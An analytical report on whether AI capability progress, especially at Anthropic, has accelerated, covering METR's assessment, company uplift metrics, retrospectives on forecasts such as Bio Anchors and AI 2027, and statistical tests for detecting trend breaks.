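The obvious explanation is size. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Opus 4.7 was on the trend line, which Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also took as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had not passed it either. If size is the whole explanation, the change is a level shift, and later models as large as Mythos should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point.

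Todd considered a fluke or catching up just as plausible, since Anthropic had been behind on the public index.

Another possibility is that Anthropic tuned its models more heavily to the tests in its own index, the AECI. Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's method and added many internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't run. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that when Ramez Naam converted the scores to the public scale, Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all companies. But the converted scores still depend on Anthropic's benchmarks, so the comparison is not an independent check on them.

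Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead on public benchmarks vary. The post *How good is Mythos?* finds it a month or two ahead of expectations on many good benchmarks, about three months ahead on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, and at most a few weeks ahead on cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found it about seven months ahead on them. The two analyses use different tests and trends. Because the model is also ahead on public tests, tuning to internal ones can't explain its whole lead, though it may explain why the AECI shows five months rather than one or two.

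Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time, though it admitted that it couldn't substantiate this publicly. Todd's figures also suggest a small effect. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6, which Todd converts to progress only 1.2 times as fast. Any benefit from using Mythos Preview in research would appear only in its successors, because people built it with the help of earlier models.

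### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some of those successors were among the models that METR studied between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of pretraining and RL, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

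Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. In its main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

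The argument depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in slope. The newer internal models kept improving quickly after the jump, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still account for part of the estimate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. By a rough calculation, this gives nearly the same gain over the past year as METR's result. The old slope was about 15 points a year, so the new one adds about 24.5. The 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old line bring the total to about 30, twice the old yearly gain. For the next year, however, METR's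 line predicts a gain of about 29 points and dprkay's about 24.5.

METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. This weakens the explanation based on size but doesn't rule it out. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the existing compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. The pretraining losses Kaplan published for Anthropic's models fell about twice as fast after April as before, which is also consistent with a real speed-up.

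METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The second explanation is the opposite of the suspicion about internal tuning.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024, proposes another explanation. The frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the same gain from large-scale RL for reasoning, a year later, and AI-assisted research would not be needed to explain it.

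This fits the 1.4 figure well. It is also consistent with METR's finding on compute, because a company can move compute into RL without increasing the total any faster. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so nostalgebraist can be right only if scaling up RL later affected the trend much more than introducing it did. METR saw Anthropic's RL data and still guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI help, Anthropic would now be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

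Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either.

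The size of the estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, METR found that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Plausible estimates run from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whoever chooses the analysis can decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

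### What the companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both release figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but the two sets hardly overlap.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research | Claude led 26% of it in August | Agents finished 46% of delegated 2–4-hour tasks in October |
| Agent use and output | Eight times as much merged code per engineer | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August |
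| Effect on staff | Informal polls averaging a 12-fold speed-up | More experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025 |
| Compute | No published split between capabilities and safety | Movement of RL compute between models during August |

The percentages in the top row aren't comparable, since OpenAI's covers only delegated tasks. Neither measures how much slower research would be without AI. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but people could have done that quarter quickly, the effect on progress is small.

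OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long its agents ran, in eight-hour days, relative to the working days of its research staff. Until June, agents had run for less time than people worked, so the figure is good evidence of rapid adoption. But eight hours that an agent spends on a failed approach still count as a full workday. High-level planning also made up very little of what the agents wrote, so most of the extra hours went to other parts of research.

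Spending on agents has grown just as quickly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's chart that spending by the heaviest tenth doubled in about five weeks, and doubts that the company can afford more than a few more doublings. If part of the acceleration comes from giving each researcher more agents, progress could slow once spending levels off, even if the models keep getting better. A trend fitted to 2026 data would then overestimate later gains.

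Anthropic's polls measure something closer to what a forecaster wants, but not very reliably. Staff vote with emoji reactions on the company's Slack. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR's first trial with programmers also showed that people are bad at judging their own speed. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would describe people's own work rather than the company's progress, since experiments still have to wait for compute. Cotra notes that 12 is close to the tenfold speed-up her calculation requires, which is encouraging, but her figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

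OpenAI's count of experiments is less subjective, but the company's compute also grew over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without help from agents.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. It reported that in the following week, the RL compute going to those models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2%. So researchers can redirect compute within days, and limiting one class of model may hardly reduce the overall amount of research. The figures don't show how much compute goes to safety work or to the agents that do research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety,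 but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### What eight times the code is worth

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, is the source of the eightfold rise in merged code, and it says the figure overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that such a rise need not mean a similar rise in research progress, but could still mean researchers are getting more than twice as much done. He starts from the natural logarithm of 8, which is about 2.

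A logarithm is a natural choice if people write the most valuable code first. Suppose the value of an extra line is inversely proportional to the amount of code already written, so a line added when the total has doubled is worth half as much. Going from one unit of code to eight then adds ln 8, or about 2.1 units of value, to the first unit's value of 1, so eight times the code is worth about 3.1 times as much.

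The result depends heavily on how fast the value of each additional line of code falls, which nobody has measured. If it falls with the square of the amount of code, eight times as much code is worth less than twice as much. If the total value grows with the square root of the amount, eight times as much code is worth 2.8 times as much. The eightfold figure may also overstate the increase in useful code, because AI tends to write longer code. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code grew far more than the number of changes proposed.

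Other objections point in the opposite direction. Researchers can't always tell in advance which ideas are valuable. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used to go untried because the coding alone could take up to two days, and that researchers now test many more ideas with AI's help. If one of the skipped ideas would have been the best of the year, the code for it was worth much more than its low priority suggested. AI also does work that produces little code. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because few people came.

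Even a threefold gain in research labour would not double progress under Cotra's assumptions. The part of progress that comes from research would speed up by the square root of three, or about 1.7 times. Training compute would grow no faster than before, so overall progress would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That would not have surprised METR, but it is well below METR's central estimate. For progress to have doubled mainly because of AI, AI would have to help researchers much more than Kwa's logarithm implies for the code, or research would have to depend less on compute than Cotra assumes.

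## What happened to forecasts that were running when a conversion changed?

Several forecasters had made predictions with specific numbers and dates before the changes described so far showed up in the data. They tended to underestimate time horizons and overestimate AI's effect on real work, with important exceptions. The best-known horizon forecast of 2026 may have been more accurate than its author later thought.

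A forecast can miss because the input grew faster or slower than expected, because the conversion was wrong, or because someone changed how they measure the outcome. If only the input was off, the forecaster can correct it and keep the rest. A bad conversion will make the next forecast wrong too. After a change in the outcome measure, it may be impossible to tell whether the forecast missed.

| Forecast | Conversion | Prediction | Evidence so far | Main source of error |
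|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Training compute to a date | 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 | Current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s | Conversion |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Date to horizon, then horizon to faster research | Four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 | Conversion |
| METR staff poll (around the end of 2025) | Date to horizon | By the end of 2026, 68% above 16 hours and 29% above 32 | Up to 27 hours in November | Unclear, because the tasks changed |
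| Cotra (January 2026) | Date to horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Unclear, because the tasks changed |
| LessWrong slowdown forecast (early 2026) | RL spending to horizon growth | Doubling time returns to seven months in 2026 or 2027 | 3.6 months in November | Input |

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much training compute such a system would need from biological comparisons, such as the computing power of a human brain. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. The date follows by division:

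years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed / orders of magnitude gained per year

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the result as an 18% chance by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra's conservative and aggressive cases gave 2% and 45% by 2036.

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's assumptions with what followed, using a report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, with a factor of 3.6 from more compute and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

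The 30% came mainly from one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Cotra adjusted this rate downwards because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark than towards something as general as transformative AI. Later research suggested that progress on this benchmark was instead slower, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find. Removing her adjustment would not have corrected the forecast, because effective compute would still have grown less than fivefold a year. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

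Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take nearly 22 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth a year, but fewer than 12 at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model had given 2043, but it gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. If the more recent estimate is right and algorithms improve sixfold a year, even that correction is too small.

So the conversion from raw compute to effective compute was wrong from the start, and reasoning models account for little of the error. On Epoch AI's index, their arrival equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate, while the error was a decade or more.

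The other half of the report, the estimate of compute needed, is disputed. Alexander thinks it has held up reasonably well. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The two views imply different dates for transformative AI. If it arrives at the end of 2027, effective compute will have grown by fewer than eight orders of magnitude since GPT-3, and Cotra's estimate will have been more than 10,000 times too high. If it arrives around 2032, her estimate will have been about right.

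Nothing that has happened by 2026 refutes a forecast of 18% by 2036. The report looks wrong by comparison with newer forecasts, which are also unproven. A fairer complaint is that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attributed this to her using fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that widened over time.

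### Three forecasts of one number

Cotra's next prominent forecast had a deadline less than a year away. On January 14, 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

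By March 5 she thought this was much too conservative. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6's individual task results than to METR's noisy 12-hour estimate for the model. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them.

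She also had a theoretical reason to expect a surge. Few projects that take a person months are indivisible. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, other agents could in principle split a much larger project into tasks of that size and delegate them. A modest gain in ability would then produce a huge gain in horizon. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

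In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Taken at face value, that is close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess, so the January forecast, which she rejected within weeks, has been more accurate than its replacement.

But the tasks had changed in between. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of five hours in November 2025 would become about 50 hours a year later. Either horizons grew more slowly than that, or the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones would have. If the old tasks would have given 50 hours, the outcome was above Cotra's 80th percentile and she was right to call the forecast too low. Comparing the same models' results on both sets of tasks would show which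 explanation is correct.

The outcome could change even without new tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that results became more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models approached the limits of the old suite. METR's correction of up to 20% that spring could have lowered a reported 30 hours to 24, making a forecast of 24 hours exactly right instead of modestly too low.

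METR's staff had made similar predictions in an informal poll, when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours. Twelve people answered the first question and ten the second, and around half were technical researchers. If the two answers come from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 22 hours. One reader objected that this was far above trend. At a doubling time of seven months, horizons would indeed have reached only about nine hours after a year.

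The staff's forecasts were much closer than the trend. A result of 27 hours falls between their two thresholds, the range their answers made most likely (39%). They also anticipated the measurement problem. The questions applied only if METR was still reporting a similar metric, and the staff gave that about a 60% chance because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours. A strict judge could declare both questions void. The second question is also still open in principle, because at 3.6 months per doubling, the longest horizon would rise from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month.

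The third forecast concerned how fast horizons would grow. Soon after METR's January revision, a LessWrong post argued that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year because developers were scaling up RL from a very low base, and that these easy gains would run out once RL took a sizeable share of compute spending. The writer's best guess was that the doubling time, then about 3.5 months, would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months by the end of that year or during 2027.

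The slowdown forecast seems right by one of METR's two November figures and wrong by the other. If the rate of doubling had fallen steadily to the old pace over the year, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about 30 hours, which is close to the measured 27. But the measured doubling time of 3.6 months seems too short for a slowdown. The doubling time is better evidence, because comparing the 27 hours with Opus 4.5's five hours mixes results from two sets of tasks. However, a doubling time fitted to many months of releases would barely change if progress slowed only in the last few, and the forecast still has 2027 to run.

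If the forecast has failed, it is probably because an input mattered more than the writer expected. RL may well be getting more expensive to scale, as the post argued, but OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026, and METR thinks AI sped up research at Anthropic. The writer had mentioned that AI might speed up research, but expected it to happen later. The post estimated that AI companies might double their pace of research once models had horizons of about six months, probably in early 2028. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic reached that doubling in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of 27 hours. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so the doubling seems to have come at a horizon nearly 40 times shorter than the writer thought necessary. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons than the public ones, which would narrow the gap.

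### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI agents taking over AI research and setting off an extremely rapid rise in capability in 2027. The scenario converted dates into time horizons, assuming that each doubling would take less time than the one before, and then converted long horizons into faster research. The team never presented 2027 as its median. Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and he suggested reading the scenario as a fast case at roughly the 80th percentile.

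At first, progress fell short of the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. Someone replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year, almost ten times as long. Another reader pointed out that the scenario had models scoring 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, while the best score was about 75%. The five-hour horizon that METR later measured for Opus 4.5 was at 50% success, which on METR's usual curve corresponds to about one hour at 80%, a quarter of the scenario's figure.

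*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters' assessment of their own work, puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace on average, with large differences between measures. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and has since overtaken it. AI's speed-up of research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was only 17% of what they had predicted. A reader asked whether large swings in the forecasters' timelines would be visible well in advance or could happen with little warning.

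Within a year, around the end of 2025, the group released a new model that converts effective compute into research ability. It used METR's time horizons to set how much compute it would take to fully automate coding. One author used a current doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, and estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of 1.1. A critic argued that the recent acceleration was temporary because developers were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. The author replied that the slower doubling time already accounted for this.

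About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The first reason listed was a switch to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revised suite on which the same models appeared to be improving faster. Part of the revision of well over a year therefore came from the change in test suite rather than from any new model.

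In August the group stopped relying on horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence on revenue and on uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up researchers. The group's timelines became only slightly shorter, and its members said they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, because a company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Comparing the spring and August medians directly would therefore understate how far the group's views had moved.

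The largest revision came less than three months later, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the doubled pace, and from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (on a logarithmic split, 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). In the scenario, AI reaches that level five months later than November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% probability to a speed-up of that size by then. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

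They got several of the new dates from simple extrapolations of AI's research taste, of how much staff say AI speeds them up, or of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. These dates ranged from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. For another, they kept the existing model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

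The filtered result deserves less trust than the model had before. If fewer than one in 25 simulated futures match what happened, the model may lack whatever caused the outcome, and those that do match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations don't share this weakness, but several depend on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves, so the extrapolations' rough agreement on 2027 and 2028 is less reassuring than it looks.

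The revision also depends heavily on one estimate whose evidence is mostly secret. Splitting METR's range of 1.3 to 3 in the same way puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. The low end is close to what the group's model had been giving, and the high end is far above it.

In November 2026, AI 2027 was too slow by one measure and much too fast by another. Anthropic seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI sped up research. But Naam calculated that the scenario's horizon for real tasks was 111 times as long as what agents managed inside OpenAI. Horizons converted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as what those agents managed, so the scenario's horizon was a little over three times the benchmark one, and the rest of the gap was between benchmarks and real work.

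If both findings are right, the authors' second conversion was also wrong. They expected research to speed up only once AI could do very long tasks by itself, but agents that fail at much of what researchers give them may already have sped it up considerably. The slowdown forecast contains the same mistake, and nobody could have seen either one in data from before 2026.

### How much of a pattern is there?

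The original trend is the clearest case of a horizon forecast that was too low. A horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR measured. In February 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum converted benchmark scores into horizons and guessed about 8.7 hours for Anthropic's newest Opus model, which METR then put at about 12. The median forecasts of Cotra and the METR staff were also below 27 hours, but the gap was so small that the change of tasks could easily explain it.

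Other horizon forecasts were too high, including AI 2027's curve and the eight hours that ryan_greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025. Cotra's guess of 100 hours also looks too high, though December isn't over. The two groups seem to differ in how the forecasters handled the change of pace in 2024. Those who extended the long-run trend ended up too low, while those who expected the acceleration itself to keep increasing ended up too high. The METR staff, and Cotra in January, assumed something in between and came closest.

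Forecasts of practical effects were mostly too high when people checked them in 2025. The clearest example is the research speed-up forecast in AI 2027, and the programmers in METR's first trial were also too optimistic. By late 2026, some forecasts of AI companies' revenue and of the pace of research at Anthropic had proved too low. Both concern AI companies, which adopt new models sooner than anyone else. Expectations for the rest of the economy may still be too high.

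A handful of cases can't establish much more than this. Even if five forecasts were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, all five would miss on the same side about 6% of the time. These forecasts are far from independent. The staff poll, Cotra's forecast and the slowdown forecast all depend on the same November measurement, so if METR's new tasks give horizons half as long as they should be, all three verdicts change. The forecasters also read one another's work and used much of the same data, and Cotra has since joined METR. People tend to write retrospectives about forecasts that were famous or badly wrong, which leaves out an unknown number of unremarkable ones. To find out whether AI forecasters tend to miss in one direction, someone would have to collect and score every forecast made before a given date, including those that nobody remembers.

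## Which tests can show that a conversion has broken, and how soon?

The forecasters in the last section mostly learned that a conversion had changed when somebody published a number far from their prediction. Statistical tests can sometimes detect a change earlier, or show that an apparent change could be due to chance. On AI capability scores, these tests would typically take about a year to detect a change in slope as large as the one in 2024, and about half as long if the scores also jumped at the same time. Comparing a few well-chosen models can be much faster if the data are public.

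### A break date chosen in advance

*Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) presents a test of whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. With one new observation, the test checks whether that observation falls inside the earlier regression's prediction interval.

Suppose a forecaster fits a trend to twelve models released two months apart, and their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. The next model's score would have to be about 7.9 points off the line to fall outside the 95% interval. The effect of a small error in the fitted slope grows over time, so a model released a year after the twelfth would have to be 9.5 points off. Now suppose that right after the twelfth model, the trend steepens from 8 points a year to 15.5, as in Epoch AI's first analysis. The sixth new release,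 a year later, should be 7.5 points above the old line, which is still inside the interval. Someone checking one model at a time would typically not notice the change until the ninth release, after a year and a half.

With more data from after the suspected break, the forecaster can compare one line through everything with separate lines before and after the date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

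S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the same sums for the two separate lines, n is the number of models, and k is the number of coefficients in each line (2 for a straight line). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If n = 16, S = 180 and S₁ + S₂ = 100, then F = 4.8, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.9, so the test finds a break.

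The forecaster has to choose the date without looking at the scores, for example by using the release of o1-preview. A date that is too late can hide a break. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations with a jump of two standard deviations halfway through. When he fitted the first 100 and forecast the rest, F was 9.1. When he fitted the first 175, F was 1.06, which is not significant, because 75 of the fitted observations came from after the jump. Forecasters who refit their trend with every release run the same risk, so it helps to keep the old line and continue measuring errors from it.

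### Searching for the date

People often pick a break date because the chart seems to bend there. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, made that search part of the test. His sup-F test calculates F for every possible break date and keeps the largest value. The largest of many values will often be high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single date chosen in advance. The usual theory can't provide that threshold, because if there was no break, there is no break date to estimate.

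Andrews therefore found the thresholds by simulation. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a corrected table, in which k × F has to exceed 11.72 for a straight line at the 5% level. If the date is fixed in advance and the sample is large, the threshold is 5.99. In the example with 16 models, k × F is 9.6, so the break is significant if the date was chosen beforehand but not if it was found by searching the data.

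The search normally leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line can closely fit two or three points whatever the true trend. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, points out that the test has little power to detect breaks near the end of the sample, the period that matters most to a forecaster. He describes an alternative, also by Andrews, that compares the latest few errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. But Epoch AI's first analysis had only 17 record-setting models. Comparing the last three with every stretch of three among the other 14 gives 12 comparisons, so one unusual earlier stretch changes the p-value by 8 percentage points.

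The published thresholds can also be too low for small samples. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of American GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and the published table gave a p-value of 0.008. When he instead simulated data with no break to see how often so large a test statistic arose by chance, the p-value was 0.106, which is much weaker evidence of a break. He had about 200 quarters, far more data than any AI index offers. The table also assumes that inputs have no trend, but dates and training compute rise throughout. Forecasters should therefore simulate thresholds for their own data.

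There may also be more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several. Their method looks for the set of dates that minimises the total squared error:

S(T₁, …, Tₘ) = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ₊₁

Here m is the number of breaks, and each term on the right is the squared error within one segment. Trying every combination of break dates would take too long in a large sample, but n observations contain at most n(n + 1)/2 possible segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and then find the best combination. For 17 models, that is at most 153 fits.

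Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that a test for one break can lose much of its power when there are two, especially if the series returns to its original behaviour. That could easily happen in AI. If OpenAI fell behind on pretraining, caught up in 2026 and then returned to its old pace, as gw's account might suggest, the first and third segments would have the same slope. Casini and Perron recommend a test that takes the largest result across different numbers of breaks, usually up to five, before counting them. They also warn that finding breaks one at a time, which works in many models, fails for linear trends. However, fitting three separate lines requires estimating six coefficients and two break dates, which is a lot for data from 17 models.

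### Adding up errors as they arrive

The tests above look back over a finished data set. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is meant for monitoring. It adds up small errors that would be unremarkable one by one. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule for detecting an upward change, which in words is

new total = max(0, old total + error − allowance)

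The test keeps a running total of errors, where each error is the new score minus the old trend's forecast, in standard deviations. It subtracts an allowance from each error so that ordinary noise doesn't build up, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen level.

This example uses the same change in trend, from 8 points a year to 15.5, and assumes that a frontier model is released every two months and that the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Each release should be 1.25 points (7.5/6) further above the old trend line than the one before. The allowance is 0.5 and the alarm level is 4.

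| Release after the break | Expected error in points | In standard deviations | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 2.08 | 1.58 | 3.83 |
| 6 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5.83 |

The alarm comes at the sixth release, a year after the break. The forecaster can then estimate when the change began by taking the first release after the total was last at zero. Here that is the second release, so the estimate is one release late.

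These are expected errors, and actual errors would vary around them. If that variation follows a bell curve, the chance of an alarm is at least 18% by the fourth release and at least 94% by the seventh.

A jump would speed up detection. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the older trend and then gained 14 points a year instead of 6. With the same noise and settings, the total would have passed 4 at the third release, in March 2025, six months after o1-preview. That month, METR noted a steeper slope among models from 2024 onwards in its first paper on time horizons. Epoch AI's formal search for a break used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break it found.

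### The price of an earlier warning

Lowering the alarm level leads to earlier detection but also to more false alarms from noise. The table below gives the detection delay on the expected path for the same change of slope. The last row is based on average run lengths from SAS, the statistical software company, converted to years at six releases a year.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
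|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, noise of 1.5 points | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Delay, noise of 3 points | 8 months | 10 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Delay, noise of 6 points | 14 months | 16 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Average time to a false alarm | 6 years | 20 years | 56 years | 155 years |

For a single series, level 2 shortens the delay by four months at medium noise, and a false alarm every six years is tolerable. But anyone who follows AI closely watches many series. With ten independent series, level 2 would produce a false alarm about every eight months, and level 4 would produce one every five to six years. Watching for slowdowns as well as speed-ups halves those times. Reducing the noise helps more than lowering the level from 4 to 3, since halving the noise from 3 points to 1.5 cuts the delay by a third without any extra false alarms.

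False alarms would come sooner for AI than these figures suggest, because the figures are calculated as if each error were independent of the one before. If one model beats the trend because its developer found a better training method, the developer's next model probably will too. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 observations to 38. At six releases a year, that is a drop from 33 years to about six.

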